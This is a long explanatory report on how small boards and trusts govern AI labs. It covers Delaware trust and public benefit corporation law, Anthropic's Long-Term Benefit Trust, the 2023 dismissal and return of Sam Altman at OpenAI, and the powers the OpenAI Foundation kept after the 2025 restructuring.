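# Governance of AI Labs by Small Boards and Trusts: OpenAI, Anthropic and Comparable Institutions

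## How boards, trusts and public benefit corporations work

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that build some of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. At most companies, the stockholders choose the board of directors, the group legally responsible for directing the business. At OpenAI, the handful of directors of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoint the whole board of the business, and at Anthropic, the handful of trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elect a majority of the board. The term "mission body" covers the Foundation, the LTBT, and any other foundation, trust or independent board that holds power over a company in order to protect a stated purpose.

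How effective that power is depends on fairly ordinary company law, nearly all of it from Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated.

### The ordinary chain of control

Stockholders elect the directors, the directors appoint the chief executive, and the chief executive hires everyone else. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company or directs those who do. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove a director without giving a reason, and some major transactions need their consent. The board makes most decisions, including hiring and firing executives, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains.

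A board decision may need only a few votes. Unless a company's own rules require more, a majority of the directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present decides the vote. On a board of five, a meeting can therefore go ahead with three directors, and two of them can pass a resolution.

Directors owe two main fiduciary duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation rather than for themselves. It includes a duty of oversight, which requires a good-faith effort to set up and monitor a system for reporting serious risks to the board. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware judges will not second-guess a decision, even one that turns out badly, if most of the directors have no conflicting interest and act with care and in good faith. A plaintiff who alleges carelessness generally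 has to show gross negligence, and even then a company's charter can spare directors from paying damages.

The law gives a board wide discretion, but directors of a conventional company have little reason to use it for anyone except stockholders, a point Anthropic made when it announced its trust. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and stockholders mostly care about returns. Directors also often receive part of their pay in stock.

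### Nonprofits and purpose trusts

A nonprofit corporation has no owners. Delaware law lets it have "members" in place of stockholders, and at OpenAI's nonprofit the directors are the members. As Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the directors therefore elect and remove one another, choose any replacements, and usually re-elect themselves. Their duty is to the organisation's stated purpose.

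According to CALI's *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*, a law school text, the state attorney general or another government official enforces the duties of a charitable trust's trustees. The people who benefit from the trust cannot sue to enforce those duties, and the donor usually cannot either. Charitable corporations are supervised similarly. The attorneys general of Delaware and California oversee OpenAI's nonprofit, and they let the company restructure in 2025 only after winning several concessions, according to *The OpenAI Governance Transition*.

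Anthropic's mission body takes a different legal form, the purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for the benefit of particular people, who can take them to court. The trustees of a purpose trust serve an aim instead, so there are no such people to sue them. English judges long refused to recognise non-charitable purpose trusts for this reason. ITPA's *The Beneficiary Principle under English law* quotes an old case: "There must be somebody in whose favour the court can decree performance."

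Delaware sets the rule aside by statute, but a trust with no beneficiary still needs someone to enforce it. Under the current law, as described in Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025), the trust's founding document can name an "enforcer". If it doesn't, the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's court for company and trust disputes, can appoint one, though the person who petitions for this needs an interest in the trust's purpose beyond that of the general public. The document can also give one person the exclusive right to enforce the trust. People have used these trusts to look after car collections and cryogenically preserved bodies, and increasingly use them to keep a business under long-term stewardship.

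Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised Anthropic on the trust's design, report in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough of its stock for long enough can enforce the trust agreement. It is slightly odd that the agreement names no one to sue the trustees on the public's behalf, since the trust exists because investors' interests and the public's may diverge.

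### The public benefit corporation

Both businesses are also public benefit corporations (PBCs), a type of for-profit company that Delaware created in 2013. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the directors of a PBC to balance three interests:

- the stockholders' financial interests;
- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- the specific public benefit that the company's charter names.

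Anthropic's charter names the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

The statute does not rank or weight the three interests. It requires the company to report to stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit, but the company need not publish the report. A PBC can also become a conventional corporation, and in 2020 Delaware stopped requiring a supermajority of stockholders to approve the change (Glover and Korn, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors*).

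The public benefit corporation is weakest in enforcement. Directors owe no duty to the people meant to receive the public benefit, so those people cannot sue over how directors balance competing interests. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can sue. If the company is listed on a national exchange, $2 million of stock is enough when that is less than 2%.

For a large AI company, the difference between the two thresholds is enormous. The Decoder's *Claude maker Anthropic files for IPO with the SEC* reports that investors valued Anthropic at just under $1 trillion in its last private funding round, which makes a 2% stake worth nearly $20 billion. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* gives an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion on listing. At that price, 2% would cost $30 billion, 15,000 times the $2 million alternative. A moderately wealthy individual could therefore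 bring such a suit once the company is listed on a stock market.

Stockholders who get into court still face a broad safe harbour. The statute deems directors to have met their fiduciary duties in a balancing decision if they were informed, had no conflicting interest, and did not decide in a way "that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Few stockholders have a financial motive to test this protection on the public's behalf. A Delaware judge first ruled on the duties of PBC directors only in July 2026, in the Court of Chancery's *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026).

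The company in that case, MPower Financing, lends to international students at American universities. In early 2025 it was running out of cash. Two of its lenders, who already held about a quarter of its stock, offered new financing in return for the right to convert some $109 million of debt into shares at $2.25 each. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021. Full conversion would give the lenders about 85% of the company. Holders of more than half the stock objected and demanded a vote, which the chief executive and the company's lawyers also recommended. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal without one, and stockholders with roughly 30% of the shares sued.

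The plaintiffs lost before trial. Directors who sell control of a conventional Delaware company must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. The judge held that this cannot be the sole aim at a PBC, whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests with other interests, including the public benefit. He then applied the safe harbour. The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was disinterested. They challenged only its search for a better price and alleged nothing specific about how it had informed itself about the students or the public benefit.

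Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, read the ruling as significant protection for boards that act with a rational purpose. Simmerman also helped draft Anthropic's trust. Glover and Korn are more cautious, noting that the plaintiffs conceded a good deal and did not use their right to inspect the company's records before suing, that the decision may face an appeal, and that the judge left open whether a stricter test might apply to sales of control. I would add only that the dispute was about money.

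 It leaves untested the case that matters most for an AI company, a claim that directors neglected the public purpose.

The safe harbour would protect a board that delays a profitable AI model for more safety testing, but also one that looks at the same evidence and releases the model. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME that PBC status gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate", and that he knew of no way for the public to sue. Whether a board uses that flexibility depends on its members.

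### Share classes

Companies can settle that question through share classes, types of stock with their own voting and economic rights. Delaware lets a charter give the holders of one class the right to elect particular directors. Only that class can then remove those directors without cause. Take an invented company with five directors and two classes of stock:

| Class | Shares | Claim on profits | Directors elected |
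|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000,000 | All | 2 |
| Special | 1 | None | 3 |

An investor who buys every ordinary share in this company owns all of its economic value but elects only two of its five directors. The holder of the special share, who has no financial stake, elects the other three. If those three want a new chief executive, they can win the vote 3–2, and the investor cannot vote them out.

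Anthropic's trust holds stock of this kind, known as Class T. The stock carries no economic rights but lets the trust elect a majority of the board, according to the October 2026 prospectus, as summarised in NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself and has to work through the directors it elects.

The security of a special share also depends on the rules for changing it. An override is a vote or amendment by which others can cancel or change a mission body's powers. Anthropic's arrangement has included an override from the start, which lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders amend the trust without the trustees' consent.

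### Why AI founders wanted a mission body

The founders of both companies expected commercial pressure to conflict with safety. Israel explained that a company benefits from having the best model on the market early, but each extra week of testing gives its safety researchers more confidence.

Anthropic's fuller argument for the trust rests on externalities, the costs and benefits that a transaction imposes on people who never agreed to it. The general public cannot bargain with a company as customers, workers and suppliers can. Anthropic expected AI's effects on the public to be unusually large, from economic disruption to threats to humanity as a whole, and laws had not yet adapted to them. It created the trust because PBC status allowed directors to weigh those effects but did not make them accountable to anyone for doing so.

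This is a good argument against letting stockholders hold the only vote, but a weaker one for any particular replacement. Fried and Reiter describe people in the trustees' position as "agents without principals", who may give in to investors or overreach and damage both the investors and the mission. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, finds that the leading AI companies believe AI matters too much to leave to corporate incentives, but resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest.

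### OpenAI from 2015 to 2023

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company with no investors and no need to make a financial return. Donors pledged $1 billion, of which OpenAI (2015) expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. By March 2019 its leaders thought they would need billions for computing power and staff, and they moved most of the work into a new "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit. According to OpenAI (2019), first-round investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the company at any one time, and only directors without one could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The company warned investors that it would be wise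 to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, later raised its commitment to as much as $13 billion, and came to own 49% of the for-profit company, by Fried and Reiter's account. Microsoft's investment gave it no vote on the nonprofit's board, whose members alone could elect or remove one another.

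## OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman, November 2023

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had six members. Four of them dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on a Friday. By the following Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back, and only one of the four kept a seat.

| Director | Position | Signed the dismissal | On the board afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | No | No (rejoined in March 2024) |
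| Greg Brockman | OpenAI's president, chairman of the board | No | No |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI's chief scientist | Yes | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website | Yes | Yes |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at a Georgetown University policy centre | Yes | No |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Yes | No |

OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove another director by written consent, without a meeting or advance notice. The board had six members, so removal took four votes. Three other directors had left earlier in 2023, and the board had not agreed on replacements. With nine directors, four votes would have been one short of a majority. Sutskever testified in an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it had not seemed feasible until those departures.

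### Five days

Field reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that the four signed the dismissal on Thursday 16 November. They named Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and told her that night.

On Friday, Murati telephoned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. GeekWire reconstructed this and much of what followed from court filings. The board dismissed Altman at noon, Pacific time, and published its announcement immediately. The directors wrote in OpenAI (2023) that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered them in doing their job, but they gave no example. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an executive. He resigned that night, as did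 the head of research and a few others.

By Saturday evening Microsoft had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues, and the directors were discussing his possible return. The directors also spoke to Anthropic about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed these talks at trial. In his deposition he said he had opposed the idea, the other directors were much more supportive, and the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He did not know which side had approached the other.

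On Sunday, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. The board instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, and issued a statement standing by its decision. Nadella then announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

On Monday, most of OpenAI's staff threatened in a letter to follow Altman. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that Sutskever signed the letter and said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced Altman's return under an initial board of D'Angelo, former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Fortune (2023) reported that these three would appoint a larger board.

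### How staff and investors reversed a lawful vote

Nobody had the legal power to overturn the dismissal. Microsoft's investment agreement gave it a veto over major decisions such as mergers, dissolution and changes to OpenAI's structure, but the board did not need its consent to replace the chief executive. Altman's return also required the directors' agreement. He pointed out on the witness stand that the board that fired him also rehired him and appointed the new members, according to *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*.

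Staff and investors could, however, make it ruinous for the directors to hold their position. Microsoft offered to hire the staff, and estimated that matching their pay and the OpenAI equity they stood to lose would cost roughly $25 billion. That averages about $32 million for each of some 770 employees, though their actual stakes were surely very unequal. Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's technology. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers, quoted in Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, an agreement earlier in 2023 covered everything OpenAI had developed short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with better-than-human general abilities. Staff who moved to Microsoft could therefore have continued much of their work there, beyond the nonprofit's control.

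Nadella testified that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that losing them to competitors would have been worse. He wanted a different board. "Surprises are bad", he said in an interview that Monday (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*).

In a letter, OpenAI staff threatened to quit and accept Microsoft's offer to hire them unless the board resigned. The usual count is 745 signatures from 770 employees, or about 97%, though Field puts the number above 750. Each signatory could expect nearly all their colleagues to move too, so leaving was much less risky than an ordinary resignation.

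The 97% is not a reliable measure of employees' confidence in Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury in Musk's lawsuit that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she trusted even less on safety. Murati's name came first on the letter, although she had supplied much of the evidence against him.

Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock market, so this was a rare chance to sell them, and the dismissal put it in doubt. The sale went ahead after Altman came back. Nobody has established how many people signed the letter for this reason, but the planned sale gave staff and investors the same interest in a quick settlement.

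The independent directors held no equity in OpenAI, so they would not personally lose money if its value fell. Sutskever, however, had $4 billion in vested shares, as implied by a text message from OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, according to Heath. He was also the first of the four to change sides publicly. Sutskever testified that he had not worried about losing his equity and had changed his mind because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed". It is impossible to tell from the documents which motive mattered more, because saving the company also protected the value of his shares.

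The directors could still have refused the letter's demands. Murati texted Altman that the letter would make no difference because they "don't care if everyone quits". When executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that letting this happen could be consistent with its mission, according to Sutskever's deposition. Sutskever disagreed. Toner's position made sense for a charity with a duty to humanity and none to investors, but Microsoft's offer to hire the staff weakened it considerably, because they would have gone on building similar systems at a company where the nonprofit appointed no directors.

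### Choosing the next board

Altman negotiated his return with support from Microsoft's executives. On Tuesday he texted them to ask which board candidates they could accept. Scott gave a "strong strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business, according to an unredacted version of the messages in GeekWire. Nadella admitted at trial that he had objected to Greene and another candidate because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Investors ordinarily have such concerns, but this is an odd way to choose directors for a charity whose purpose is to benefit humanity.

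Nadella also proposed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board. Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of his suggestions had a background in safety. He replied that he had not thought safety was the problem and wanted a board mature enough to keep OpenAI from collapsing. He added that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions.

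Altman eventually proposed Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, objected that Summers was "so mercurial" and that Altman's future would be in Summers's hands, but Altman accepted him. McCauley was concerned about Taylor. She testified that Altman had recommended him for the board before the dismissal and that, as she remembered it, Taylor had mentioned that he had known Altman for a long time.

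Musk's complaint, which HackerNoon published, calls the new directors "compliant allies handpicked by Altman and blessed by Microsoft". The messages support much of this, since Altman proposed the names and Microsoft vetted them. "Compliant" is harder to support. The old board had lost control of the outcome but still obtained concessions in return for its consent: D'Angelo, who had signed the dismissal, stayed on the board, Altman and Brockman gave up their seats, and Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct.

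Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, and Desmond-Hellmann, former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman and Instacart chief executive Fidji Simo joined as new directors. Summers resigned in November 2025 after revelations about his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. By May 2026 the board had eight members. Taylor was chair, and D'Angelo was the only one left of the four directors who had dismissed Altman. The newer members included Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general.

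### The outside review and the sworn evidence

Taylor and Summers oversaw the investigation and hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's conclusions in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected his dismissal to destabilise the company.

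OpenAI released no full report. Altman recalls that the new directors received oral briefings on the details, but someone involved disputes this. Shivon Zilis, who sat on OpenAI's board until early 2023, testified that her greatest concern was the firm's failure to tell the public what had really happened (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. But her complaint is fair, because outsiders could not check the firm's conclusions against its evidence until Musk's lawsuit made some of that evidence public.

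The directors' later accounts are much more specific than their announcement. Toner testified to "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause, involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, as quoted by Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. McCauley agreed in her deposition that six incidents had contributed:

- Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
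- He told the board that a joint safety panel had approved three enhancements to the GPT-4 model, which the directors came to regard as a misrepresentation.
- He did not disclose that a test version of GPT-4 had gone out in India without that panel's review.
- He did not tell the board before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.
- He misrepresented McCauley as having said that Toner should leave the board.
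- He claimed that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted another model, GPT-4 Turbo, from safety review.

Toner also testified that Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund but had not told the directors, although he sat on the board as a supposedly independent member with no financial interest. She said that in April 2023 he suggested D'Angelo leave over a conflict of interest that did not meet the standard the board had agreed on. She thought Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove him because he had become a more active director.

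Most of the incidents McCauley described involve safety in some way, which is hard to reconcile with WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns did not cause the dismissal. The conflict depends partly on what counts as a safety concern. McCauley and Toner said they could not rely on what Altman told them about safety checks, but they did not testify that a particular model was too dangerous to release. For a board whose main job was to oversee safety, being unable to rely on that information is a safety problem, even if WilmerHale classes it as a loss of trust.

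Altman denies the central charge. He testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and blamed "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He described ChatGPT's release as a research preview of existing technology and said the directors had discussed a chat product for months, but conceded that he had probably not emailed them about the launch. The claim about GPT-4 Turbo is the best corroborated. Murati, who wanted Altman to stay, testified that he had falsely told her the legal department saw no need for a safety review, according to Peters's *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*.

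Sutskever's evidence has a weaker foundation. At the independent directors' request he wrote a 52-page memo, and on its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. He had not checked her stories with several of the people they concerned, because it "didn't occur" to him, and he knew of no other director who had done so. Asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, he said he had thought he knew at the time but realised in hindsight that he did not. He added that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

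Scott gave a less flattering account of Sutskever's motives. In an email to colleagues that Sunday, published in *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026), he wrote that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss". Scott thought competition for computing power was part of the quarrel. However, he was writing from outside OpenAI, and his account would not explain why three other directors signed.

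### Why the dismissal failed

The simplest explanation is that the directors made a bad decision and everyone else corrected it. Altman's defenders can point to an unchecked memo that relied heavily on one executive, and to that executive's view that Altman should stay. WilmerHale's finding that his conduct did not mandate removal gives them only limited support, because it means the directors had a choice, and the firm accepted that they were entitled to dismiss him.

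The directors' best reply is that they could not rely on Altman to keep them informed. Part-time directors depend on the chief executive to tell them what the company is doing, and Toner had concluded that Altman was not motivated to help them oversee it. A warning or a new reporting rule works only if the board can believe the reports. More independent directors might have helped, but Toner testified that Altman had contributed significantly to a deadlock over appointing a safety expert, while generally proposing candidates from commercial startups. This evidence gave the directors good grounds for losing confidence in him, but it is much more doubtful that they had to act that week, before anyone had tested the evidence.

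Critics of the board's methods have the easier case. MacLellan (2023) wrote that the board bungled the firing, and Nadella called the process "amateur city". The directors gave their interim chief executive less than a day to prepare, then replaced her within two days. They accused Altman of a lack of candour without publishing an example. Nadella says he never got a specific explanation, and Altman told the court that the board offered little justification, according to Quartz (2026). Even Sutskever thought the process was rushed, which he blamed on the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

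Part of the defence of the directors is that they needed secrecy. Sutskever sent his memo by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he feared that if Altman learned of the discussions about removing him, he would "find a way to make them disappear". That fear may justify silence before the vote, but it does not explain why the directors said so little afterwards, when they had the memo and their own experience to draw on.

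Toner puts much of the blame on Murati, who said she would serve only if the board could "legitimize" its decision and did not tell her staff that her own complaints had helped bring it about. "She didn't realize that she was the wind", Toner testified. Murati, however, says she pressed the directors for a fuller justification and feared the company would blow up, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. Yet she had texted Altman that the directors had walked her through all their reasons. On either account, the board's plan depended on Murati as an ally, but the directors had not first secured her support.

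The third explanation is that no board could use this power against both the staff and the main investor, so better preparation would not have saved the decision. In support of this, within three days Microsoft had offered jobs to a workforce with tens of billions of dollars at stake, and one of the four directors had changed sides. Having no equity protected the independent directors' judgement but gave them no way to keep staff from leaving. Zilis found it "terrifying" that Nadella could describe Microsoft as below, above and around OpenAI.

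One failed attempt does not show that the board's power to dismiss the chief executive was unusable, especially when the board made so many avoidable mistakes. If Murati had described her own experience of Altman at Friday's staff meeting, fewer employees might have signed the letter, and Microsoft's offer would have attracted fewer of them. Nadella wanted stability more than he wanted to hire OpenAI's staff, so he might have accepted a credible successor. These are guesses, and the pending share sale would still have given employees a reason to sign.

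I think the most defensible explanation combines the last two. Poor preparation turned the staff against the board, and once the staff and Microsoft were acting together, the directors' legal authority gave them little power. A better-prepared board might have prevailed, but it would first have needed the support of senior executives and probably Microsoft, so its legal freedom to act without consulting them meant little in practice.

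In a 2024 article for *The Economist*, quoted by TIME, Toner and McCauley argued more broadly that the pressure of enormous profits would make self-regulation unenforceable and that governments had to take an active part.

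## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and the powers its foundation kept

In September 2024, ten months after the failed dismissal, news outlets reported that Altman planned to remove the business from the nonprofit board's control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee the nonprofit, could sue to stop the plan. They negotiated with OpenAI for about a year, and the resulting agreements set out most of the powers the OpenAI Foundation has today.

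### From the first plan to the final agreements

Investors wanted the restructuring. They put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in late 2024, and according to The Fletcher School, that money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business without profit caps. Fried and Reiter add that SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, apparently set a similar condition for new funding.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would run the whole business. The nonprofit would own a minority of the shares, with no special powers, and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Press reports valued the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% of the company, depending on how the company was valued.

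A campaign of former OpenAI staff and advocacy groups set out the main legal objection in April 2025, in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. OpenAI's charitable purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, which is different from building it. The campaigners argued that control over how the company develops AGI is so important to this purpose that the directors would breach their duty by giving up that control.

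OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025 and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It told employees that it had listened to civic leaders and to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Jennings had opened her review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser.

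OpenAI may also have had the less public-spirited aim of blocking a hostile takeover by Musk. The Financial Times had reported in February that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit for this purpose, and such rights protect the sitting directors as well as the mission.

Not For Private Gain identified a gap in the revised plan in a follow-up letter. The people running the existing company had to put the mission above everything else, but directors of a PBC would only have to balance it against other interests unless the company's certificate of incorporation required more. Three days later, OpenAI (2025) complained to Bonta's office that its most powerful critics were spreading a "false narrative" and that many of them, including Musk, would profit if it faltered. Musk did own a competitor, but his motives had no bearing on the legal point, and the attorneys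 general eventually took up part of it.

Bonta's office and OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October. Jennings published a statement of no objection on similar terms the next day.

### Who owns OpenAI

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the business, now called OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI's *Our structure* values that stake at about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

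The Foundation gave up its claim to all profit above the investors' caps in exchange for its 26% stake and a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, cited in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, argued that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the company. Outsiders cannot judge whether the exchange was fair without the terms of the warrant and the old caps. In the memorandum, Bonta's office relied on OpenAI's representation that the deal was financially fair or reasonable for the nonprofit.

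Microsoft secured access to OpenAI's models through 2032, including any AGI, which its earlier agreement had excluded. It also keeps rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until an expert panel verifies that OpenAI has achieved AGI, whichever comes first. Fortune (2025) reported that in return Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider and any claim on OpenAI's consumer devices, and that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

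The Foundation's percentage stake has probably fallen since then. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If investors spent all of that on new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to about 22%, worth some $190 billion. Its control of the board does not depend on that percentage.

### Appointing and removing directors

The Foundation's control comes from a special share class, Class N common stock. As long as the Foundation keeps at least one Class N share, it has a majority of the votes in elections for the company's board. Only the Foundation's board can give up the stock.

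Under the memorandum, the Foundation has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors, but only "the power and authority" to remove them, which others can also do. Transformer incorrectly reported that the Foundation had the sole power to do both. OpenAI's statement that the Foundation "can replace directors at any time" is accurate but omits that others can remove them too.

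The certificate lets stockholders other than the Foundation remove directors. According to Fried and Reiter, holders of two-thirds of the votes attached to shares outside the Foundation's hands can do this, but they can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) instead describes a two-thirds vote of the company's shareholders and treats the Foundation's shares as an obstacle to reaching it. Assuming one vote per share and the October 2025 holdings, Fried and Reiter's version requires about 49% of all the company's shares. If the Foundation's shares count towards the total, the other stockholders need about 67%, or nine-tenths of everything they own. Fried and Reiter's account is more specific. Under their version, Microsoft alone held more than a third of the relevant votes at closing, so the other investors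 could not have removed a director without Microsoft.

By September 2026 the company had nine directors, so stockholders could remove at most three in a year. Fried and Reiter think this power has "little bite", since the Foundation can immediately appoint replacements of its choice. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that investors could use it against directors who seem too devoted to the mission. Investors cannot take over the board this way, but they can remove individual directors, and a director who expects to be removed may hesitate to delay a valuable product.

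Dismissing OpenAI's chief executive has become harder. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) summarises an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor whom Musk's lawyers called as an expert witness. Since October 2025, dismissal has required the votes of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, whereas a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough. Altman is the only employee among the nine directors, so six of the other eight would have to vote against him, and three could block his dismissal. The Foundation could in principle get round this by replacing the directors who refused.

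### The six approvals

The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to do any of the following:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- change the public benefit stated in its certificate;
- sell the company or its material assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create or issue other stock that can vote for directors, with exceptions for a class called Class B;
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder.

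These approvals protect the structure but do not cover ordinary business. The company's own board controls decisions such as choosing a chief executive, setting prices or signing a government contract.

At closing, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter was also a director of the company. OpenAI chose this overlap "to avoid fragmented governance". When the Foundation approves one of the six actions, most of its directors have therefore already considered it as directors of the company. The memorandum requires annual training for directors on their two sets of duties and, within a year, at least one more director who serves only the Foundation.

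A stock market listing could test these protections. Wehner (2026) reported that OpenAI had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, so the terms of its shares after a listing are not public. Not For Private Gain (2026) has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive a listing.

### The mission-only rule and the safety committee

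On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any ...". Under the certificate, directors who follow this rule have met their fiduciary duty and face no liability for doing so. The rule removes the discretion directors of a public benefit corporation normally have. On other matters, the ordinary balancing duty still applies, and a director could lawfully give profit a third or a fifth of the weight. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where commercial interests can also conflict with the mission.

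The rule's scope depends on the phrase "safety and security", which OpenAI has not publicly defined. The memorandum makes clear only that the phrase includes decisions of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board. Fried and Reiter expect safety issues to arise in many AI projects, which would make the rule broad. But the company could read the phrase narrowly, perhaps to cover cyberattacks and biological weapons but not a chatbot's effect on users' mental health.

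The SSC oversees the safety of the company's model development and deployment. It can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all of the company's board and committee meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

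The memorandum also promises the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. This could matter more than the power to halt a release, because the company would have to wait for the committee to agree, whereas a halt works only if the committee learns of the danger in time and acts. A contract between the Foundation and the company determines which actions need approval, and the committee's wider authority comes from a board resolution of September 2024. OpenAI had published neither document by September 2026. The memorandum describes the right as "consistent with current practice", but that practice was not public either.

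The Foundation's board could narrow some of the SSC's authority. It would have to give Bonta's office advance notice of a material change, though the memorandum sets no minimum notice period and does not require his consent. The committee's power to halt releases is better protected, because OpenAI has agreed that the committee will keep it, and neither side can end the memorandum alone.

### What the attorneys general can do

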